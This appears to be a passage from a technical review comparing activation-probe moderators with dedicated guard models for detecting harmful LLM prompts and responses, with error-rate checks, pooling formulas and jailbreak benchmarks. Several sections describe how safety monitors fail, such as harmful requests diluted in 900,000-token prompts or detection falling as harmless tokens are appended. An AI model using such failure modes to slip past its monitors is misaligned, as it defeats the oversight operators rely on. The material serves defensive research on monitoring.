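Accuracy depends on the two error rates and on the share *p* of test items that are unsafe. In per cent,

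accuracy = 100 − *p* × FNR − (1 − *p*) × FPR

Accuracy must lie between 100 minus the larger error rate and 100 minus the smaller one, whatever the value of *p*. Three of the 64 accuracies in the preprint fall outside this range. The permitted ranges below are calculated from the reported error rates. The version Wu and colleagues published in the proceedings of the 2024 CCS security conference may contain different figures.

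| Baseline and test set | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy permitted by these rates | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverDam, BeaverTails | 4.752% | 8.101% | 91.9% to 95.2% | 89.50% |
| GPT-4, BeaverTails | 17.647% | 67.347% | 32.7% to 82.4% | 83.00% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, HateXplain | 29.319% | 24.417% | 70.7% to 75.6% | 68.00% |

GPT-4's accuracy on BeaverTails may be 58% instead of 83%. Its error rates there correspond to 9 of 51 safe responses flagged and 33 of 49 unsafe responses missed, which would be 42 errors in 100 items. All eight pairs of GPT-4 error rates fit samples of 100 items, although the paper lists only the full test sets.

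A sample this small would make GPT-4's results imprecise. If its accuracy of 74% on HateXplain came from 100 posts, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 points, and Legilimens' 82.19% lies just within that margin. The comparison with Llama Guard 2 on this dataset is more reliable, because its error rates are consistent with a sample of 2,000 posts. Its accuracy was 71.40%, almost 11 points below Legilimens.

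Two of Legilimens' own reported accuracies also look slightly too high. On OIG-Safety, its error rates are 1.0% and 13.7%. The figures for three baselines imply that half of the test items are unsafe, so Legilimens' accuracy would be 92.65%, not the reported 94.67%. On HateXplain, its error rates correspond exactly to 266 errors among 1,525 safe posts and 315 among 1,525 unsafe posts, which together make up the full test set of 3,050. Its accuracy would then be 80.95%, not the reported 82.19%. Legilimens would still have the highest accuracy on both sets.

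These checks can't show whether the accuracies or the error rates are wrong. A table might combine results from different runs, samples or thresholds. Differences of one or two points in this comparison therefore deserve little weight.

### BeaverDam and Legilimens on the same data

The fairest comparison is between Legilimens and BeaverDam on the ordinary BeaverTails responses. Both learned from the BeaverTails training set and use LLaMA-family models of about 7 billion parameters, though Legilimens uses a newer one. BeaverDam's developers trained the whole model for moderation, while Wu and colleagues trained only a small classifier.

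BeaverDam's reported accuracy is 89.50%, which is 1.39 points higher than the 88.11% reported for Legilimens. But the preprint also gives an accuracy of 87.28% for the same configuration of Legilimens, with the same error rates, which would make BeaverDam's lead 2.22 points.

The error rates imply a larger lead for BeaverDam, of at least 3.2 points, because its accuracy would be at least 91.9% and Legilimens' at most 88.65%. If 54.5% of the responses are unsafe, as estimated above, the accuracies would be about 93.4% and 88.4%, a difference of 5 points.

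For an operator whose chatbot mostly gives safe answers, the difference in false alarms would matter more than the difference in missed unsafe responses. At the reported rates, BeaverDam would flag about 48 of every 1,000 safe responses, and Legilimens about 120. Of every 1,000 unsafe responses, BeaverDam would miss about 81 and Legilimens about 114.

On the jailbreak version of BeaverTails, BeaverDam's error rates also imply a higher accuracy than the reported 73.75%. The implied figure is about 84%, which would put BeaverDam level with Legilimens.

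The gap also depends on the host. With Dolly, the weakest of the five hosts, Legilimens was 8 points below BeaverDam's reported accuracy.

With LLaMA2, however, a three-layer network came within about one to five points of a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained for this dataset. A small probe can therefore come close to a fine-tuned classifier about as large as the probe's host model, at least on responses like those in the probe's training data.

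## Later accuracy comparisons with dedicated guard models

In the 2024 comparison, the guard model trained on the same data as Legilimens beat it by a few points. Both approaches have improved since. Four studies from 2026 compare newer probes with newer guard models, but in two of them the probe was trained on data from the same sources as the test items, while most of the guard models were not.

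### Guard models since 2024

Qwen3Guard is now the usual reference point for these comparisons. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that classifies text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Operators can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To find controversial examples, the developers trained versions of the model on different mixes of safe and unsafe data and selected the texts on which the versions disagreed.

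The table shows average F1 scores. The English figures come from the Qwen3Guard report, and the multilingual ones come from *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a configurable moderation platform.

| Guard model | English prompts | English responses | Multilingual responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.3 | 83.7 | 78.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 85.8 | 79.9 | 63.5 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 82.9 | 78.1 | 69.5 |
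| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.4 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.9 | 67.5 | 53.4 |

Qwen3Guard's English averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, but an operator can't know in advance which mode that will be. The 4B model would average 85.6 on prompts in strict mode alone or 86.2 in loose mode alone, about level with WildGuard. Its lead on responses depends less on switching modes, because strict mode alone averages 83.6.

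Newer guard models continue to appear, such as the compact one presented in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) for jailbreak prompts, disguised text and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model will read. The rankings above and the main comparisons in the four probe studies leave out Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API, which Wu and colleagues tested in 2024, so it is unclear how these two would compare with current guards.

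### Middle layers and final layers

Legilimens uses the final block by default, and Wu and colleagues tested earlier blocks only in combination with it. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each layer of Qwen3 4B, using hidden states averaged over all tokens of a text. The middle layers did best, with an average F1 of about 79% across seven benchmarks. They suggest that middle layers represent abstract meaning, including harmful intent, while the last layers shift back towards predicting the next token.

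Their moderator, SIREN, combines all layers. A penalty on the size of the weights makes each layer's probe rely on relatively few of its inputs. SIREN ranks these inputs by weight and keeps the largest until they account for a set share of the total, usually 60% to 90%. In Llama 3.2 1B, a share of 60% leaves only 571 of 32,706 numbers. SIREN then multiplies the numbers from layer *l* by

*α*(*l*) = (*f*(*l*) − *f*(min)) / (*f*(max) − *f*(min))

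where *f*(*l*) is the F1 of that layer's probe on validation data, and *f*(min) and *f*(max) are the lowest and highest values among the layers. The worst layer gets a weight of 0 and the best a weight of 1. Finally, a small neural network classifies the combined numbers.

This raised F1 by about 8 points over the best single layers. Some of that gain may come from the network being nonlinear, unlike the single-layer probes. The layer weights matter little, since weighting all layers equally lowered the average by only 1.3 points.

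The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM), from *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, allows a cleaner comparison because it uses the same kind of classifier for one layer as for several. It reads only the state at the last token of the prompt, the position that this literature also calls the first-token state because the host predicts its first response token there. For each layer, it computes the average state of harmful prompts, *μ*(H), the average state of safe prompts, *μ*(S), and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new state *h* to an average *μ* is

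*d*² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)

In the standard form of this classifier, the score is half the difference between the squared distances to the two averages. The terms that are quadratic in *h* cancel, which leaves

*s*(*h*) = (*μ*(H) − *μ*(S))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − (*μ*(H) + *μ*(S)) / 2)

A positive score means the prompt is closer to the harmful average. Each layer's classifier is a linear probe whose weights are computed directly from the averages and the covariance.

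The covariance can correct the error in the earlier invented example, where a detector treated refusal as a sign of harmfulness. The two group averages were (4, 1) and (−4, −1), with refusal as the first coordinate and harmfulness as the second. Suppose refusal has a variance of 16 within each group, harmfulness has a variance of 0.25, and the two vary independently. Each weight is the difference between the averages divided by the variance, which gives 8 / 16 = 0.5 for refusal and 2 / 0.25 = 8 for harmfulness. The harmless question about options trading, at (3, −1), now scores 1.5 − 8 = −6.5, so the detector correctly passes it.

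MLPM adds up the layers' predictions using learned weights, again with a penalty that removes most layers. The table gives the average F1 on eight sets of prompts.

| Host model | Final layer | Best single layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.25 | 87.43 | 88.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.18 | 86.98 | 87.55 |
| OLMo2 7B | 89.44 | 89.78 | 90.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.36 | 85.88 | 85.95 |

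An earlier layer usually carries slightly more usable information about harm than the final one. The best single layer beats the final layer by 0.3 to 2.8 points, but these figures somewhat overstate the advantage because the layer was chosen using the test results. The best layer also depends on the host model and the dataset. MLPM gives the most weight to middle layers in Llama, Mistral and Qwen3, but to the final layers in OLMo2.

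The closest equivalent to Legilimens in these experiments is a small neural network that apparently reads only the final layer. It averaged between 83.9 and 87.2, so MLPM's classifier and extra layers together add about 2 to 4 points. These results are for prompts, and the gain on responses could differ.

MLPM was also nearly as accurate with a reasoning model, whose first generated token begins the reasoning rather than the reply. On the eight prompt sets, it averaged 86.3 with the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B and 86.5 with the ordinary chat version. On one benchmark, reading the state at the end of the reasoning instead raised F1 by at most half a point, and it lowered F1 in the smallest models. A trained probe can evidently detect a harmful prompt before the model starts to reason about it.

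### Training on the benchmark's own data

Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models built on the same base models. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for detecting unsafe and safe items, so they can't be compared directly with ordinary F1.

| Base model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 (Llama Guard 3) |
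| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 (Llama Guard 3) |

SIREN trains 14 million parameters for Qwen3 4B, which Jiao and colleagues put at 250 times fewer than the guard model's. This count excludes the host model, which SIREN also needs.

SIREN had a large advantage in training data because it learned from 236,528 texts in the training splits of the same seven benchmarks, while the guard models ran as released. Even so, both sizes of Qwen3Guard did better than SIREN on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix.

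SIREN's largest lead over Qwen3Guard 4B was on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where it scored 91.2 against 78.3. SIREN's training data included 1,344 of the dataset's 1,680 prompts, so the test had at most 336 prompts unless it reused training items. Without this benchmark, SIREN's average lead falls from 3.3 points to 1.7.

The guards' sensitivity also varied more between benchmarks than SIREN's did. Qwen3Guard 0.6B caught 95% of harmful items in SafeRLHF, a set of responses, but 63% in Aegis, a set of conversations with language models. Jiao and colleagues take SIREN's steadier results as a sign that general-purpose models represent harm consistently, but a classifier that had learned each benchmark's labels would also produce steady results.

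They also trained SIREN on the internal states of the guard models themselves, which helps to separate these explanations. With Llama Guard 3 8B, macro F1 rose from 77.0 for the guard's own verdicts to 87.1 for SIREN. Both results used the same underlying model, so the ten-point gain must come from SIREN's classifier and its training data. SIREN also scored slightly higher on the guards' states than on those of the general-purpose models, by 0.8 points for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen3 4B.

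Results for MLPM show how much familiar training data can be worth. With Llama 3.1 8B as the host, its F1 was as follows.

| Training data | Tested on Aegis | Tested on ToxicChat | Tested on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 90.1 | 62.5 | 76.4 |
| ToxicChat | 71.0 | 83.7 | 77.1 |
| WildGuardMix | 85.1 | 69.2 | 88.0 |

Training on the benchmark's own data beat the best alternative by 5 points on Aegis, 11 on WildGuardMix and 15 on ToxicChat. SIREN's lead over Qwen3Guard is smaller than any of these gains, so training data alone could account for it. Its larger lead over Llama Guard 3 is harder to explain this way, but Llama Guard 3 is also a weaker guard model.

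The same caution applies to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026), whose design is close to that of Legilimens. Its classifier is a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters that reads the last token at the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B and is trained separately for each dataset.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, plain prompts | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
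| BeaverTails | 84.1% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.5% |

Khatri and colleagues used the roughly 100,000 plain prompts in WildJailbreak and left out the adversarial ones, so the score of 99.1% does not measure how well the probe handles jailbreak prompts. On the other two datasets, the probe missed 18.6% of unsafe items.

Khatri and colleagues copied the guard models' scores from other papers instead of running the guards on their own test items. Their probe scored higher than Llama Guard 2 on both BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0, and higher than WildGuard on AEGIS 2.0. It scored lower than guards from the datasets' own developers. BeaverDam's published F1 on BeaverTails is 89.9, about 7 points higher than the probe's. NemoGuard, which Khatri and colleagues did not include, scored 86.8 on AEGIS 2.0 prompts in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, about 3 points higher than the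 probe. In both comparisons, the probe and the guard had access to the same kind of data, though the test conditions may differ.

### Equal training data and unfamiliar tests

Comparing MLPM with WildGuard is fairer, because both were trained on WildGuardMix. The first column of the table gives the average F1 on all eight prompt sets. Two of these sets contain no safe prompts, so a system that flags everything would score 100 on them, and it would score 95 on a third. The second column excludes those three sets. The last column gives the average share of harmless prompts flagged in seven sets of ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics and programming.

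| System | All eight sets | Five mixed sets | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPM on OLMo2 7B | 90.18 | 85.08 | 0.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 88.93 | 83.10 | 1.3% |
| MLPM on Llama 3.1 8B | 88.30 | 82.53 | 0.8% |
| MLPM on Mistral 7B | 87.55 | 81.62 | 1.1% |
| MLPM on Qwen3 8B | 85.95 | 79.74 | 0.7% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 85.62 | 81.76 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.56 | 74.05 | 0.4% |

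WildGuard beat MLPM on three of the four hosts. Mistral is the most comparable host because WildGuard is a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, and WildGuard led there by 1.4 points. On the WildGuardMix test set, WildGuard and MLPM on Llama both scored 88.04. A probe on a suitable host can therefore perform about as well as a guard of similar size and training, though the study did not include Qwen3Guard.

Neither SIREN nor the guard models had trained on Think, a test set of reasoning and answers written by reasoning models. SIREN outperformed the guard models on it, with an average lead of 11.2 points among the 8-billion-parameter models. However, Think partly resembled SIREN's training data, because its prompts came from the BeaverTails test set and SIREN had trained on other BeaverTails examples.

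In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained probes and a text classifier on the same 20,000 prompt-response pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half of them safe. The probes were linear or nearly linear and read layer 48 of 64 in Qwen2.5 32B. The text classifier was Qwen2.5 7B, adapted by training a small set of added weights. They also tested a 4-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard as released.

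For the test, Qwen2.5 32B answered prompts that used two kinds of jailbreak attack. Of the 829 answers, 346 were harmful and 483 were safe. Guan and colleagues set each threshold using 89 separate answers, aiming for a false positive rate of 1% or 5%. The counts below are calculated from the reported rates.

| Monitor | AUC | Missed / false alarms at the 1% setting | Missed / false alarms at the 5% setting |
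|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.972 | 91 / 12 | 16 / 50 |
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.982 | 36 / 19 | 5 / 92 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B | 0.995 | 25 / 1 | 6 / 30 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.996 | 17 / 10 | 11 / 27 |

The last-token probe and the text classifier fine-tuned on the same data had similar AUC values, but the probe made more errors. At the stricter setting, the probe missed 91 harmful answers and raised 12 false alarms, while the classifier missed 25 and raised one. The thresholds are imprecise because only 51 of the 89 calibration answers were safe. Even so, the classifier made fewer errors of each kind at both settings, although the probe drew on a much larger model.

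This is the strongest evidence against the claim that hidden states make a probe more accurate than a guard. It comes from one host, one layer and two attacks, so a probe that combined several layers might have done better. The probes' main advantage in the study is that they add far less computation.

The comparison changes when the monitor has to judge answers while the host is still writing them. The probe that averages all tokens caught 90.8% of harmful answers and raised an alarm on 8.1% of safe ones, while the fine-tuned text classifier caught only 57.5% and raised an alarm on 16.3%. Qwen3Guard, which was trained for streaming, caught 94.8% and raised an alarm on 5.8%, so the fine-tuned classifier probably did poorly because it was trained on complete answers. The last-token probe had the same problem, catching 61.8% of harmful answers and raising an alarm on 14.5% of safe ones.

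### Policy changes, explanations and closed hosts

An operator may prefer a guard model even at equal accuracy, because some guard models, such as Llama Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, take a written policy as input. An operator who decides to allow fictional violence, for instance, can rewrite a sentence of the policy and try the new rule the same day, whereas a probe has the old rule built into its weights.

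Qwen3Guard's two modes show how much policy affects a score. The 8B model's F1 on ToxicChat is 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, while on Aegis it is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The better mode differs because the two benchmarks have different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

An operator can also make a probe stricter or looser by changing its threshold, and retraining it takes few resources. MLPM averaged between 84.0 and 87.1 on the four main hosts with 1,000 training examples, and between 79.2 and 85.7 with 100. Those tests varied the number of examples under an existing policy and did not try a new policy, which would also require newly labeled examples. A guard that follows written policies could label them, but a probe trained on those labels would probably inherit the guard's mistakes.

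Guard models can also output reasons for their verdicts. Qwen3Guard outputs the category of harm and, for a response, whether the host model refused. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* cites YuFeng-XGuard, which its developers describe as an interpretable guard that reasons about its verdicts. An explanation helps a user appeal a verdict and helps a reviewer notice a misread joke, but even a fluent explanation may not match the computation that produced the verdict.

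Probes offer less here than dedicated guard models do. An operator can train a probe to name categories of harm, but MLPM chose correctly among 14 kinds of harm and "safe" for only 65% to 67% of prompts. SIREN classifies an average over tokens, so it can also score each token separately and highlight the words that look most harmful. Jiao and colleagues illustrate this with examples but do not measure how accurate the highlighting is.

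The hardest objection to answer is that a probe works only with the host model it was trained on, whereas a guard model works with any host, even a closed one, and keeps working when the chatbot changes. A probe's accuracy also depends on how its host was trained. MLPM averaged 77.6 to 81.8 on the versions of the four main hosts without instruction tuning, compared with 86.0 to 90.2 on the tuned versions.

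An operator without access to the host model's internal states can run the conversation through an open model and probe that model instead. Guan and colleagues did this for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had lost much of its safety training through fine-tuning. They replayed its conversations through Qwen2.5 32B and substituted a refusal for each answer that the probe flagged. The share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. But this requires running a second large model on every conversation, which adds the kind of computation that Legilimens was designed to avoid.

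## Two positions compared with every position

A moderator that reads one state relies on the host model having carried all the relevant information to that position. Pooling instead combines the states at many positions into one verdict. In Guan and colleagues' tests on complete answers, a probe on the average of all tokens' states missed far fewer harmful answers than a probe on the last token's state. But some pooling methods do worse than reading a single state.

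### Pooling rules

Most pooling rules start with a score for every token. If *h*(*j*) is a fixed layer's state at position *j*, a linear probe with weights *θ* gives that position the score *u*(*j*) = *θ* · *h*(*j*). The rules differ in how they turn the *n* scores of an *n*-token text into one. The first six rules below are those compared in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). The last two come from the experiments in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

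| Rule | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | *u*(*n*) |
| Mean | [*u*(1) + … + *u*(*n*)] / *n* |
| Maximum | The largest *u*(*j*) |
| Maximum of rolling means | The largest average of *w* consecutive scores |
| Softmax | Σ *a*(*j*) *u*(*j*), with weights *a*(*j*) proportional to exp(*u*(*j*) / *τ*) |
| Attention | Σ *a*(*j*) [*θ*(v) · *h*(*j*)], with weights *a*(*j*) proportional to exp(*θ*(q) · *h*(*j*)) |
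| Moving average | The largest *E*(*j*), where *E*(*j*) = *α* *u*(*j*) + (1 − *α*) *E*(*j* − 1) and *E*(0) = 0 |
| MultiMax | The sum over heads *k* of the largest *v*(*k*) · *y*(*j*) |

The weights *a*(*j*) sum to 1. In softmax pooling, a token's score also determines its weight, and the temperature *τ* sets how strongly high scores dominate. Attention pooling learns two vectors, *θ*(q) for the weights and *θ*(v) for the values, so a token with a high value can still have little effect on the result. McKenzie and colleagues show a prompt in which the word "jammer" had a high value but "research" and "purposes" had the highest weights, and the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes.

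In MultiMax, a small neural network first converts each state *h*(*j*) into a shorter vector *y*(*j*). Each head then scores every position with its own learned vector *v*(*k*) and picks the highest-scoring one, so different heads can respond to different parts of a text. Kramár and colleagues also combined attention with rolling means in their rolling attention probe, which takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

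The table below applies the rules to three invented texts. The first is harmful and has eight tokens with the scores −1, −1, −1, 3, 2, −1, −1, −1, so the harm is in the fourth and fifth. The second is the same text followed by 92 harmless tokens that each score −1. The third is harmless and has eight tokens, of which the fourth scores 3 and the rest score −1. The windows are two tokens wide, *α* is 0.5 and *τ* is 1. Attention gives tokens with positive scores five times the weight of the others. MultiMax has a second head, whose highest score is 1 in all three texts.

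| Rule | Short harmful text | The same with 92 harmless tokens added | Harmless text with one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mean | −0.13 | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| Maximum | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Softmax | 2.45 | 0.61 | 2.55 |
| Attention | 1.19 | −0.68 | 0.67 |
| Moving average | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.06 |
| MultiMax | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

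Averages over the whole text, weighted or not, fall as harmless text accumulates. The maximum does not fall, but it cannot distinguish two harmful words in a row from one stray word. Rolling means separate all three texts correctly with a threshold of 2, because neighbouring tokens must score high together to exceed it.

The example understates how well the last-token rule can work. A real last-token probe has its own weights, trained at that position, and the final state draws on all the earlier tokens. If the host's final state still contains information about the harm, the final score could well be high. The −1 in the table applies to a host whose final state does not contain that information.

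The order of averaging and scoring also matters if the probe is a neural network. A linear probe gives the same result either way. A neural network that scores each state separately can respond strongly to the few that indicate harm. If it receives an average of 2,000 states instead, it has to detect the harm after those few have been mixed with the rest.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe with each of their six rules on the internal states of Llama 3.3 70B. The probes had to detect high-stakes conversations, those in which the model's output could have serious consequences in the real world. The training texts were synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o. On six outside datasets, attention, softmax and mean pooling performed best, with similar results, while the last-token probe consistently did poorly. The maximum and the rolling mean nearly matched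 the best three on medical data, where a few specific words may be enough to show what is at stake.

McKenzie and colleagues explain the ranking by noting that judging the stakes of a conversation often requires context from all of it, and only the mean, softmax and attention rules take every token into account. In principle a last-token state can also draw on every token, so the result suggests that the host's last-token state did not represent the stakes in a form a linear probe could use. All the probes read layer 31 of 80, which the researchers had selected with an early probe design. Another layer might have suited the last-token probe better.

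A conversation can also be high-stakes without being harmful, as when a frightened person asks about chest pain. If a chat model has been trained to refuse harmful requests, its internal state at the end of the prompt is more likely to reflect whether the request is harmful than whether the conversation is important.

The study's best probe had the weaknesses expected from the invented example. It classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Its score also fell when a request for ways to harass people followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

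### Prompts of 900,000 tokens

Dilution becomes a serious problem when users paste in whole books or code repositories. Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and tested them on much longer ones, made by adding code from public repositories to a request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

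The table gives the error rates in per cent. For each probe, the researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that performed best on validation data. They chose thresholds that made false alarms on ordinary traffic especially rare.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.50 |
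| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.00 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 |
| MultiMax | 15.31 | 0.40 | 7.76 |
| Rolling attention | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.70 |

On short prompts the probes are fairly similar. On long ones, the mean and attention probes miss nearly everything, while the moving average and MultiMax catch nearly everything but flag far too many harmless prompts. (In the text of the paper, the problem with attention on long prompts is too many alarms. The error rates show the opposite.)

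A short calculation shows why attention fails. Suppose the harmful request is 20 tokens long and each of its tokens receives *e*^*g* times the weight of an ordinary token. For the request to receive half the total weight in a text of *n* tokens, 20 *e*^*g* must equal *n* − 20, so

*g* = ln((*n* − 20) / 20)

The gap *g* has to be 3.9 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 10.7 in one of 900,000. A probe trained only on short prompts can fit them without learning such a large gap. Training on long prompts, which does require the larger gap, reduced the share of missed attacks from 87.88% to 1.34% but was 22 times as expensive.

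The maximum has the reverse problem, because every additional token is another chance for a stray high score. If an ordinary token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the probe would flag about 1% of harmless texts of 1,000 tokens and nearly all harmless texts of 900,000. MultiMax did much better, but its results were fragile. A version with more heads (20) flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts.

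Rolling attention has the best balance among the probes trained only on short prompts. Averaging within ten tokens suppresses isolated high scores, and taking the highest window prevents the rest of the document from diluting the request. A variant found by AlphaEvolve, an automated search, performed about as well overall, and the difference was not statistically significant. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

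This study does not show how a design like Legilimens would perform on long prompts, because the published comparison includes no probe that reads only the last token. All the probes judge prompts, so the comparison does not cover responses either. The failure of the mean does not show that a single state would also fail, because the host's own attention, which was trained on long texts, produces the last-token state.

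### A planted passage

*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) compares the single vector with the full sequence. Its method reads every position with little extra computation by using the draft head, a small component that many recent models already include to generate text faster. The draft head guesses the next few tokens so that the main model can check several at once. In Qwen3.5, it is a single transformer layer that takes the main model's final-layer states for the whole sequence and stores intermediate results for every position.

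Speculative Probing adds one more position to the end of this stored sequence and fills it with a learned vector, called a soft prompt, instead of a real token. The draft head's attention gathers information from all earlier positions into the new one, and a weighted sum of the resulting state gives the verdict. This is in effect attention pooling, using the attention of a layer already trained on text. Training adjusts only the soft prompt and the weights of the sum, which for Qwen3.5-9B are two vectors of 4,096 numbers. The method can also chain several soft prompts, feeding the output of each step into the next.

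For the first experiment, the researchers took long documents, inserted a passage of personal data into half of them, and cut them all to 2,048 tokens. They trained each probe on 1,000 documents and tested it on 100. With Qwen3.5-9B as the host, a neural network that read a single vector was 72% accurate. MultiMax and Speculative Probing were both 100% accurate.

The paper calls the weaker probe a "last-token" probe but describes its input as the average of the final-layer states. If that description is right, the experiment shows how averaging affects the detection of a short passage in a long document, but does not test how well the last token alone would do. Other differences were that the single-vector network had 8.4 million weights to fit to 1,000 examples and that MultiMax used a middle layer instead of the final one. The passages also came from a different collection than the documents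 around them, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting a change of subject.

Three further tasks show more clearly when one position is enough. According to the paper, the single-vector probe in these tasks reads the last token at the final layer. The table gives percentage accuracy with Qwen3.5-9B as the host and one soft prompt for Speculative Probing.

| Task | Last token | MultiMax | Speculative Probing |
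|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user's request contradict the system prompt? | 80.2 | 92.9 | 90.1 |
| Does a reasoning trace repeat itself pointlessly? | 89.5 | 87.5 | 91.5 |
| Does a reasoning trace explore several hypotheses? | 76.5 | 87.0 | 84.5 |

How well a last-token probe works depends on more than the length of the text. The last token was enough to detect repetition in reasoning traces of up to 8,192 tokens. A model that is repeating itself is often still doing so when the trace ends, and the repetition affects what it will write next. A contradiction can be harder to detect from the last state, even in a short text. In one example, the system prompt requires at least 27 highlighted sections and the user asks for exactly 26. Detecting the conflict requires comparing the two numbers, and the host may not compare them unless its answer depends on it.

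Speculative Probing also helps to separate the effect of position from that of layer. Its draft head starts from the same final-layer states as the last-token probe, so its lead of about ten points in detecting contradictions must come from the other positions or the extra layer of computation, not from a better choice of host layer.

### Mostly short prompts

The gap is much smaller on the task closest to prompt moderation. Zhang and colleagues trained the probes on 10,000 prompts in several languages and tested them on 500. All the prompts were under 2,048 tokens, and most were under 50.

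| Method | Accuracy on the multilingual test | Accuracy on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 74.1% | 69.0% |
| MultiMax | 80.5% | 69.0% |
| Speculative Probing, two soft prompts | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 74.5% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 67.3% | – |

The three probes again used the internal states of Qwen3.5-9B. MultiMax beat the last-token probe by 6.4 points on that model and by 2.8 points on the larger Qwen3.5-27B. With 500 test prompts, each accuracy has a margin of error of about four points, so the 2.8-point lead may be due to chance. The 6.4-point lead may be partly due to MultiMax's use of a middle layer, since other studies have found that middle layers carry more usable information about harm than the final layer.

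The last-token probe came level with Qwen3Guard, but it had the advantage of training on the dataset that supplied the test.

On WildGuardMix, which none of the probes had trained on, MultiMax lost its entire advantage, while Speculative Probing kept its accuracy. A probe that takes the highest score at any position can easily learn individual words that mark unsafe prompts in one dataset but mean little in another. Speculative Probing also uses every position, so its result shows that access to the whole text can help on unfamiliar data if the pooling rule is right. However, this evidence is limited because it comes from a single transfer between two datasets with one host.

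### Evidence for the last token

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, a workshop paper by Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), compared positions in prompts directly. Its detector, HERALD, reads one position at every layer. It measures how far the state at each layer points in a direction that separates harmful from safe prompts, then uses seven numbers to summarise how this measurement changes from layer to layer. A tiny neural network classifies the prompt from those numbers.

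Changing only the token that HERALD reads gave the following F1 scores.

| Token read | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 80.6 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| Mean of all tokens | 84.1 | 83.7 | 87.2 |
| Last token | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

HERALD works on prompts, before the host has generated anything, so its "first token" and "last token" are both prompt tokens. The "last token" row tests the state at the end of the prompt, which is the first-token state that Legilimens uses for prompt moderation. The "first token" row, at the top, tests the state at the first token of the prompt, which "captures only initial context", according to the paper. The top row is therefore not evidence against using the state that produces the first generated token.

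The scores in the top row are also suspiciously high for a position that has no access to the rest of the prompt. The measure probably explains this, since HERALD scored 77.2 with Llama even when Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced the harm directions with random ones. A score near 80 therefore requires little information about the prompt, which makes the gap of two to three points between the mean and the last token more substantial than it looks.

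HERALD's comparison leaves out the rules that did best in other studies, such as attention and rolling means. It shows that using the end of a prompt works better than taking a plain average, at least for the mostly short prompts in common safety benchmarks.

To test how quickly the last state loses information about earlier text, Mohammad and Bayazıt appended harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts. With Llama as the host, F1 fell as follows.

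| Harmless tokens appended | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, last token | 86.3 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 81.5 |
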